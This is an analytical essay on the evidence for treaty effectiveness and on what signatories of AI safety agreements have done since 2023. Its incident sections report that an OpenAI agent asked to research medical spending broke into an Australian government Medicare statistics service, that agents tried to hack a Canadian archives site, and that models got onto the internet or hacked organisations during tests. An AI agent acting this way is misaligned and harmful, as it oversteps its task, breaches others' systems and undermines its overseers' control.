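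Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, the best performers included the GATT and the Treaty of Asunción, which founded the South American trade bloc Mercosur.

The studies measured outcomes as different as migration, torture and air pollution, so the reviewers needed a common scale. In their published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), they proposed expressing each effect in standard deviations, with 0.2 counting as small and 0.8 as large. According to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, the reviewers converted the results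 to Z-statistics instead.

A Z-statistic divides an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.02 has a Z of 5. An effect of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3 has a Z of only 1.7, which researchers would usually treat as possibly due to chance. The review is therefore better evidence on whether treaties had an effect than on how large it was. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that a weak result can also mean that researchers haven't studied a treaty enough.

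Economists disagree even about how much WTO membership increases trade, and their estimates depend on which trading partners they study and how they account for other trade agreements.

### Thin evidence on enforcement

The reviewers compared four mechanisms: transparency (sharing information), oversight (monitoring), complaints (hearing grievances) and enforcement (sanctions such as fines or expulsion). Outside trade and finance, treaties did better only if they had enforcement. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that without enforcement, future treaties on other subjects "are unlikely to be worth their considerable effort". The November 2026 Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which isn't a treaty, relies mostly on transparency.

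But the counts that Down To Earth reports from the paper give this advice a narrow base:

| Subject | Treaties in the review | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, only two of 33 treaties had enforcement, and both were environmental. Any other advantage those two had would look like an effect of enforcement. None of the security treaties had enforcement, so the review can't show whether enforcement would help an agreement on a subject such as military AI.

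Nearly half of the trade and finance treaties studied had enforcement mechanisms, but enforcement made no difference. Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus for its article *Do International Treaties Work?* that these treaties worked with or without them.

A likely reason is that trade partners can punish each other without a formal clause. If a country raises a tariff, its partner notices at once and can raise one in return, and the exporters who lose sales will press their government to back down. Human rights treaties lack this mechanism because a government gains nothing by mistreating its own citizens in reply to a neighbour's abuses. Under the compliance condition, a trade agreement therefore starts with a high chance of detection and a benefit that the other side can withdraw.

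Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to do better, which gives some support to starting an AI agreement with a small group. Poirier suggests that small groups may be more like-minded or feel more accountable. But the effect of the negotiating forum is hard to separate from that of the treaty's subject. Treaties from economic bodies such as the WTO had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies and human rights organisations did not.

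Studies found that treaties had the largest effects right after signing, much smaller effects after ratification and none after taking legal force, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Hoffman infers that treaties work through contact and shared norms more than through law. If so, non-binding AI declarations could achieve more than their legal status suggests. However, governments may also sign treaties when they have already begun to change, so the effects measured after signing may include reforms that the treaties didn't cause.

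### Why full compliance can mean very little

Suppose ten countries consider a treaty that requires developers to test new models for dangerous abilities. Only the six that already require such tests sign. A year later, those six still require them and the other four still do not. Although the treaty changed nothing, a researcher comparing the two groups would find full compliance among members and a large difference between members and non-members.

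Suppose a stricter treaty requires governments to hold back any model that fails, which none of them does yet. If five countries sign and three comply, compliance is only 60%, but three countries have changed their behaviour.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that many treaties asked for so little that states had no reason to cheat, and that deeper agreements would need stronger enforcement. They were responding to scholars who had taken high compliance as a sign that treaties need little enforcement.

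The earlier example of states A and B supports them. The safety standard cost B 3, the package was worth 2 a round to B, and A had to catch one breach in six. Suppose a stricter standard costs B 4 and brings it no extra safety. B now saves 4 by cheating, and the package is worth only 1 a round. If B gives future rounds the same weight as before, A has to catch at least 44% of breaches (4 ÷ 9). Raising the cost of the standard by a third therefore more than doubles the required detection rate. To return that rate to one in six, A would have to offer chips worth about 4.7 instead of 3.

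Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Poirier and Hoffman link the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more harm than any other treaty in the review, including more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them. If these governments' human rights records were worsening anyway, a simple comparison would make the convention appear responsible.

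*Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* (Reinbold, 2019) found a more favourable result by choosing the comparison more carefully. Nearly every country eventually joined, so Reinbold compared 43 less developed countries that adopted the convention in 1990 with 21 that waited until after 1992. For each early adopter, Reinbold built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of late adopters that resembled it in the late 1980s. Over the first three years, vaccination rates rose by about 4 to 5% more in the early adopters. Child deaths also fell slightly more, but that could be due to chance.

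More conventional methods showed no consistent, significant effect, so some of the disappointing results in the literature may be due to the methods rather than the treaties. Reinbold's own result isn't conclusive either. In the late 1980s, about 51% of infants in the early adopters received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, compared with 69% in the late adopters. The early adopters therefore had more room to improve, and matching can only partly correct for this difference if few late adopters started from a similar level. The child labour finding also calls for caution because, as Reinbold notes, the data are so patchy that an earlier researcher had to estimate many of the missing values.

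### Punishing states or helping them

Downs and colleagues were responding partly to the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who argued in 1993 that states generally intend to keep their promises. The Chayeses attributed most breaches to ambiguous rules, a lack of money or skilled staff, or changes that take longer than expected. They also argued that sanctions are costly and that governments seldom use them. They therefore thought a treaty body should clarify the rules, publish how members are doing and help those that fall behind.

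This describes some likely AI breaches well. A country without a testing institute can't evaluate a frontier model, no matter how severe the penalty is. Two governments can also disagree in good faith about whether an incident was a "serious failure of control". But as with the ozone treaty's aid to Russia, help works only for states that want to comply. It wouldn't stop a state that is secretly training a banned model.

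The Hoffman review found no association between better results and transparency, oversight or complaint procedures, which seems to count against Chayes and Chayes. But the review tests only part of their argument, because money and technical help were not among the four mechanisms it covered. Negotiators may also add inspectors to the treaties where they most expect cheating, so those treaties could have worse records than others even if the inspectors helped.

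An AI agreement will have to deal with both deliberate breaches and those caused by a lack of capacity, and at first it may be hard to tell them apart. It could offer help to a member that reports its own failure and reserve penalties for one that hides it. A government that lacks the capacity to comply would then have a reason to report it.

### Does linkage work in practice?

The most direct tests of issue linkage come from military alliances, some of which also promised trade. A sample of signed treaties can't show whether linkage helps states reach agreement, because it leaves out the talks that failed. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) therefore collected data on failed European alliance negotiations and combined them with data on successful ones.

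In a doctoral thesis, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast used matching, which compares negotiations that were similar in other measured respects. From 1860 to 1945, an offer to add economic terms raised the probability of an alliance by 36 percentage points. This effect is large, but governments that already trusted each other may have been more willing both to offer economic terms and to sign, and matching cannot fully account for trust because no dataset fully captures it.

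*Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) found that offers of trade had no positive effect from 1815 to 1859. These offers may have been worth little at the time, since trade treaties spread through Europe only after Britain and France signed one in 1860. Offering a state chips it does not want, like the H200s that Chinese firms declined to order, could fail for the same reason.

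*Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast, 2013) also tested whether linkage makes states keep their commitments, using buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are or have recently been at war. Allies have strong reasons to abandon these states because they are so exposed to invasion. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies, fewer attacks by third parties, and less invasion and occupation than buffer states in other alliances.

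Poast argues that if linkage helps in a case as hard as military alliances, it should help almost anywhere. That inference is weaker for AI because a state can train a model in secret, whereas everyone can see when an ally fails to send its army. Trade provisions may raise the cost of breaking an agreement, but they don't make a hidden breach easier to find.

Formal institutions seem to make linkage more effective. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) studied American negotiations with Japan and the EU over agriculture, one of the hardest sectors to open to trade. Davis argues that linkage raises the stakes, which gives groups with no interest in farming a reason to want the farm talks to succeed. An institution makes the link more credible. Parallel tracks like the US-China talks are at a disadvantage because a hint that AI cooperation depends on tariffs is easy to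 deny and ignore.

### Human rights and forest clauses in trade agreements

Human rights clauses resemble an AI package more closely than alliances do, because they make trade benefits depend on what a government does at home. The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton found that "hard" clauses, which let partners withdraw benefits over abuses, reduced repression.

Spilker and Böhmelt (2013) first closely reproduced this result in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*. Their estimate for 1977–2002 implies that a hard clause lowered a country's odds of a worse score on a five-point repression scale by about 31%. They then used data on 174 countries and 249 trade agreements up to 2009, and matched each year that a country spent under a hard clause with a similar case without one, taking account of trade, democracy and the human rights treaties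 a country had ratified. After this correction for selection, the clauses had no effect on compliance. They argued that governments accept hard clauses mainly when they expect to comply anyway.

Hafner-Burton had answered this objection by arguing that countries with good records and countries with bad ones both join such agreements. Individual cases also suggest that the clauses sometimes work. In 1995 the European Community withheld reconstruction money from Rwanda after its army violated the rights of many people while clearing a refugee camp. The Community resumed payments when the government agreed to prosecute those responsible, although France had undercut the sanctions by continuing to send its own aid. A clause can change a few governments' behaviour without shifting the average much, so the findings from the cases and the statistics may both be correct.

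Environmental clauses have a more encouraging record, at least for forests. The economists Ryan Abman, Clark Lundberg and Michele Ruta used satellite data to compare trade agreements with and without provisions on forests or biodiversity. Forest loss increased after agreements without such provisions. In similar agreements that included them, the provisions entirely offset that increase. The provisions may work partly because satellites can detect forest loss whatever a government reports.

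### How far trade treaties are a guide to AI

Chip sales have many of the features that make trade agreements work, since a buyer notices a missing shipment and a seller can stop the next one. Safety tests take place inside a country and are much harder for outsiders to see, like the practices that human rights treaties try to change. The success of trade treaties is therefore evidence that the economic half of a package would hold up, but not that the safety half would. Only studies of linkage between economic and other commitments address the safety half, and their findings on clauses about domestic behaviour conflict.

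The Hoffman review also covered only treaties among three or more countries. That excludes an agreement between just the United States and China, which many proposals treat as the essential first step.

A treaty's average effect across countries matters less for AI than for child health, because a single holdout with advanced models could account for most of the danger. Strict clauses make holdouts more likely because they deter the governments that would have to change the most.

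Catastrophes are also too rare to use as a statistical outcome, so researchers would have to measure what members do, such as how often they delay a model that fails a test. Before signing, governments could make this possible by publishing which tests they already require and which models they have held back. Reinbold could estimate the convention's effect on vaccination only because countries had records from before the convention and joined it at different times.

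## What signatories of AI agreements have done

Companies and governments have had up to three years to act on the promises they have made about AI since the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Outside groups have checked the companies' safety promises fairly closely. There is less evidence about governments and about economic promises, and much of it comes from press reports.

### How companies kept the Seoul commitments

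The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit are easier to check than most AI agreements because they included a deadline. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories after the 10 February 2025 deadline. Ten had missed at least one part of the commitments, and six received an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B−.

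Four more companies have signed since Seoul, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, 12 of them had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. Six, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

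Publishing a framework costs a company little compared with following it. METR found that eight of the 12 frameworks set conditions for halting a model's development. Nineteen months after the Seoul summit, only eight of the 20 signatories had published such conditions, which could cost them more than any other rule in their frameworks.

Even those rules leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk was "material and unjustifiable". Meta's test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous model might pass if a rival had already released a similar one. No company promised to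 let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The latest broad review is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices in general. The three reviews judged different things, so their results don't form a trend:

| Review | What it judged | Best result | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | Whether 16 signatories met the deadline in full | B− (Anthropic) | Six Fs |
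| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | The content of 12 frameworks | 34% (Anthropic) | Median 18%, lowest 8% (Cohere) |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | The safety practices of nine companies | C+ (Anthropic) | C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind; Fs for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral |

The percentages make the companies look worse than they are, because few companies in a young industry would do well against nuclear standards. But a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the companies could have done much better with practices already in use.

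Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute, which grades the companies, has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the institute's index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That objection doesn't explain why Mistral had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which requires a framework for regulators, so it may have one that it hasn't made public.

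### Why companies weakened their promises to pause

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced some of its binding commitments with industry-wide recommendations that it did not promise to follow alone.

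Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to pause. But they would pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

A company's promise to pause only if its rivals do is a form of the participation condition. A company that pauses alone loses customers while its rivals carry on, and it may not make the world much safer. A conditional promise is therefore more believable than a unilateral one, but it can't take effect until somebody settles what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide, and the companies have so far defined none of these.

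### Safety institutes have expertise but depend on goodwill

Britain and the United States set up safety institutes after Bletchley, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that government-backed institutes have spread to more countries. Their budgets differ widely. Britain's began with £100 million, while Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million in 2024. Australia's has A$30 million and advises the government but has no legal powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*.

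Two of the institutes changed their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, with more emphasis on crime and national security, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The new names reflect different priorities, but both institutes have continued to test models.

AI safety institutes mostly depend on companies to give them access to models voluntarily. At Bletchley, some companies agreed to let the British institute test models before release (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) explains how this dependence limits international cooperation. If an institute passes a company's secrets to foreign partners, the company may stop cooperating, and the institute often can't compel it to continue. The paper therefore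 recommends that the British and American institutes freely share testing standards and definitions of incidents, but not the results of pre-release tests. Members of the institutes' international network had promised to share results only "as appropriate".

The institutes have nevertheless completed some joint tests. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Members of the wider network had run three joint exercises by mid-2025, the third on AI agents. The exercises helped the institutes compare their methods, as Bletchley's signatories had asked, but gave no institute a say in whether a company could release its model.

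### Who reports under the Hiroshima framework

Companies in the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework answer a questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers in full. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted reports by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral hadn't, although they are based in G7 countries. The other three are Chinese.

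The index classes all three reports as "substantive", but it tracks whether companies took part, not how good their answers were. Participation can mean little. OpenAI, for example, had filed a report under a framework whose questions cover incident management, yet it told the institute in a separate survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of an incident, a gap that mattered within weeks.

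### How long governments waited to hear about incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, which the company had asked to research medical spending, broke into the Australian government's statistics service for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed most of what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

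| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets in and retrieves non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs the service see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its system | 88 |
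| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

(Press reports usually say that OpenAI took 84 days to send the email, because they count from 18 June, the date in the United States.)

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice. OpenAI told reporters it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI also said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

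OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay, the 29 days between recording the incident and sending the email. The Australian government hadn't noticed the breach during the first 54 days either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese ordered investigators to find out why. The last nine days of the delay were within the government, partly because staff checked the inbox only once a day.

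A reporting deadline would have shortened only the time between discovering the incident and reporting it, since deadlines normally run from discovery. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. With a 15-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. But both states' definitions mostly require death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach probably wouldn't have counted. Neither law clearly requires companies to inform foreign governments.

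A named contact might have helped as much as a deadline. Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company sent its email to the public inbox. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which is supposed to monitor harms from AI, did not learn of the breach from the company, either directly or through that email. The Paris Declaration, signed two months later, still doesn't name anyone to receive such reports.

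On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the Medicare case wasn't among them. OpenAI puts incidents that affect other organisations on what it calls its "Slow Track". There are good security reasons to delay publication while a victim repairs its systems, but they don't justify telling the victim late.

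AI agents tried and apparently failed to hack the website of Canada's national archives on 28 May and 9 June. The Canadian government heard about it more than three months later, in late September, from the AI research firm Transluce, according to LBC's *Rogue AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website*. Transluce said the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. A rule that makes developers report their own incidents won't help much if nobody knows whose agent was involved.

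Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models got out onto the internet or hacked other organisations during tests, as Global News' *Canada watching OpenAI’s Australia hack ‘closely,’ officials say* (2026) reports. Several big developers have agreed to warn one another about threats and vulnerabilities. In February 2026 their industry group said that members had successfully shared such information, but did not say which companies had shared what. Outsiders can measure delays only in cases that became public, and the record would look worse if it included incidents that companies never discovered or reported.

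In November Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, it plans to create an AI regulator and require companies to report incidents within a fixed time, and those that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. Its earlier national AI plan had dropped a proposal for mandatory rules. Australia had signed the Bletchley Declaration three years before, so the breach seems to have changed its policy more than the declaration did.

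### What Pax Silica has delivered so far

Pax Silica's flagship project is a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone at New Clark City in the Philippines, which signed the Pax Silica Declaration in April 2026. *Clark AI hub seen breaking ground before 2028* (Ayeng, 2026) reported that officials expected construction to begin before President Marcos's term ended. On 30 May, Jacob Helberg, who leads the initiative, unveiled a ceremonial marker at the site, according to Gulf News' *Philippines* (2026).

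The paperwork has taken longer than planned. Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica details remain ‘work in progress’* (2026) quotes a Philippine finance official who called the project "a work in progress" in September. The two governments had reportedly hoped to sign its legal framework during a regional summit in mid-November, but they didn't. HeadTopics' *Philippines says Pax Silica deal not to be signed at ASEAN Summit* (2026) quotes a trade official who still expected to sign by the end of the year and saw no serious obstacle. As of 12 November, the government had not announced a new date, according to Daily Tribune's *BCDA shakeup won’t derail Pax Silica push* (2026).

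Officials hope participating countries will put about $10 billion into the first phase and that total investment will eventually reach $40 billion to $70 billion. Cebu Daily News' *Pax Silica could bring 200,000 jobs to PH* reports that more than 50 companies have shown interest and that the full benefits are about a decade away. An opinion article, Eurasia Review's *Pax Silica Needs A ‘Follow The Money’ Reality Check* (2026), objects that these figures are projections, not commitments. It calculates that the projections imply $210,000 to $538,000 of investment per job, so which industries come matters a lot.

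The firmest funding commitment is the State Department's promise to work with Congress to deliver more than $100 million in aid for infrastructure, logistics and energy projects at nearby Subic. That equals about 1% of the first phase. The zone also won't give the Philippines more computing power of its own, because the government has ruled out data centres there and wants factories that process minerals and make components.

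One project can't represent an initiative with 25 signatories, and eight months is a short time to build anything. It is also too early to judge common security controls, because the working groups that might design them come from a declaration signed on 15 November.

### Do signatories keep economic promises better than safety promises?

It is too early to tell whether signatories keep safety commitments more reliably than economic ones. Twelve of 20 companies published safety frameworks within 19 months, while the Philippine industrial zone project had no signed legal framework after seven months. But a few employees can write a safety framework in a few months, whereas an industrial zone takes years.

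It makes more sense to compare steps of similar difficulty. The AI companies and Pax Silica's members both started with easy ones, such as writing a document or unveiling a marker. Four of the AI companies weakened their promise to pause as they came closer to the point where they might have to give something up to keep it. Pax Silica's members haven't reached their difficult step, which is paying for the zone.

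An economic promise is easier to check than a company's use of its own danger threshold, but only when the beneficiary can tell exactly what it is owed. The Philippine government will certainly notice if the promised $100 million never comes, whereas outsiders may never find out that a company has decided a model is just below its threshold. The San Francisco signatories' promise to "endeavor" to give partners access to technology is much less specific than the promise of $100 million, so it is harder to check.

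### Did the declarations change anything?

Critics see few results from three years of summits. In November 2026 AI100, a Stanford University project that assesses the effects of AI, concluded that international talks on AI safety had brought no progress, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026). The project called the summits, treaties and declarations fragmentary and said the declarations had no legal force or effect on norms. It also found that the discussion had moved from safety to economic gains.

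The texts repeat one another. At Bletchley in 2023, governments resolved to build up safety testing; at Seoul in 2024, companies promised to assess their models; and in September and November 2026, political leaders called for testing again. Later versions are sometimes weaker. The Paris signatories, for example, left out the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy models whose risks companies could not keep below set thresholds.

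Signatories have made some progress. Governments had no AI safety institutes before Bletchley, and several can now test a frontier model with their own staff. The safety frameworks have also acquired some legal force. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must supply a framework to the AI Office. Lawmakers had an easier job because companies had already written frameworks that a law could refer to. At the time of the Seoul summit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had said that the voluntary commitments would need formal regulation behind them.

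It is much harder to say whether the Seoul commitments caused any of this. Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, eight months before the summit, so some signatories promised to do what they were already doing. Others published or expanded theirs as American and European legal deadlines approached. A company that improved its framework in 2026 might have been responding partly to Seoul, the new laws, bad grades from outside reviewers or the year's accidents.

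Comparing signatories with other companies doesn't settle the question either. In the Future of Life Institute's index, which scores companies out of 4.3, the five signatories with published frameworks average about 1.8. The two signatories without one, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Mistral, score 0.88 and 0.33. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which never signed, score 0.87 and 0.47. Signing alone seems to have made no difference, but signatories that published a framework score higher on average.

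However, all five companies with frameworks are American or American-owned, and the other four are Chinese or French. The gap in grades could come from American law, from larger safety budgets or from the grading, since a good framework raises a company's grade. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations statistically, and the more careful companies may also have been more willing to sign.

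Australia's planned reporting law may provide better evidence. If it takes effect while similar countries still rely on voluntary reports, researchers could compare how long the same company takes to notify each government. They would need to know when companies discovered their incidents. In the Medicare case, that information became public only because a senator asked for the documents.
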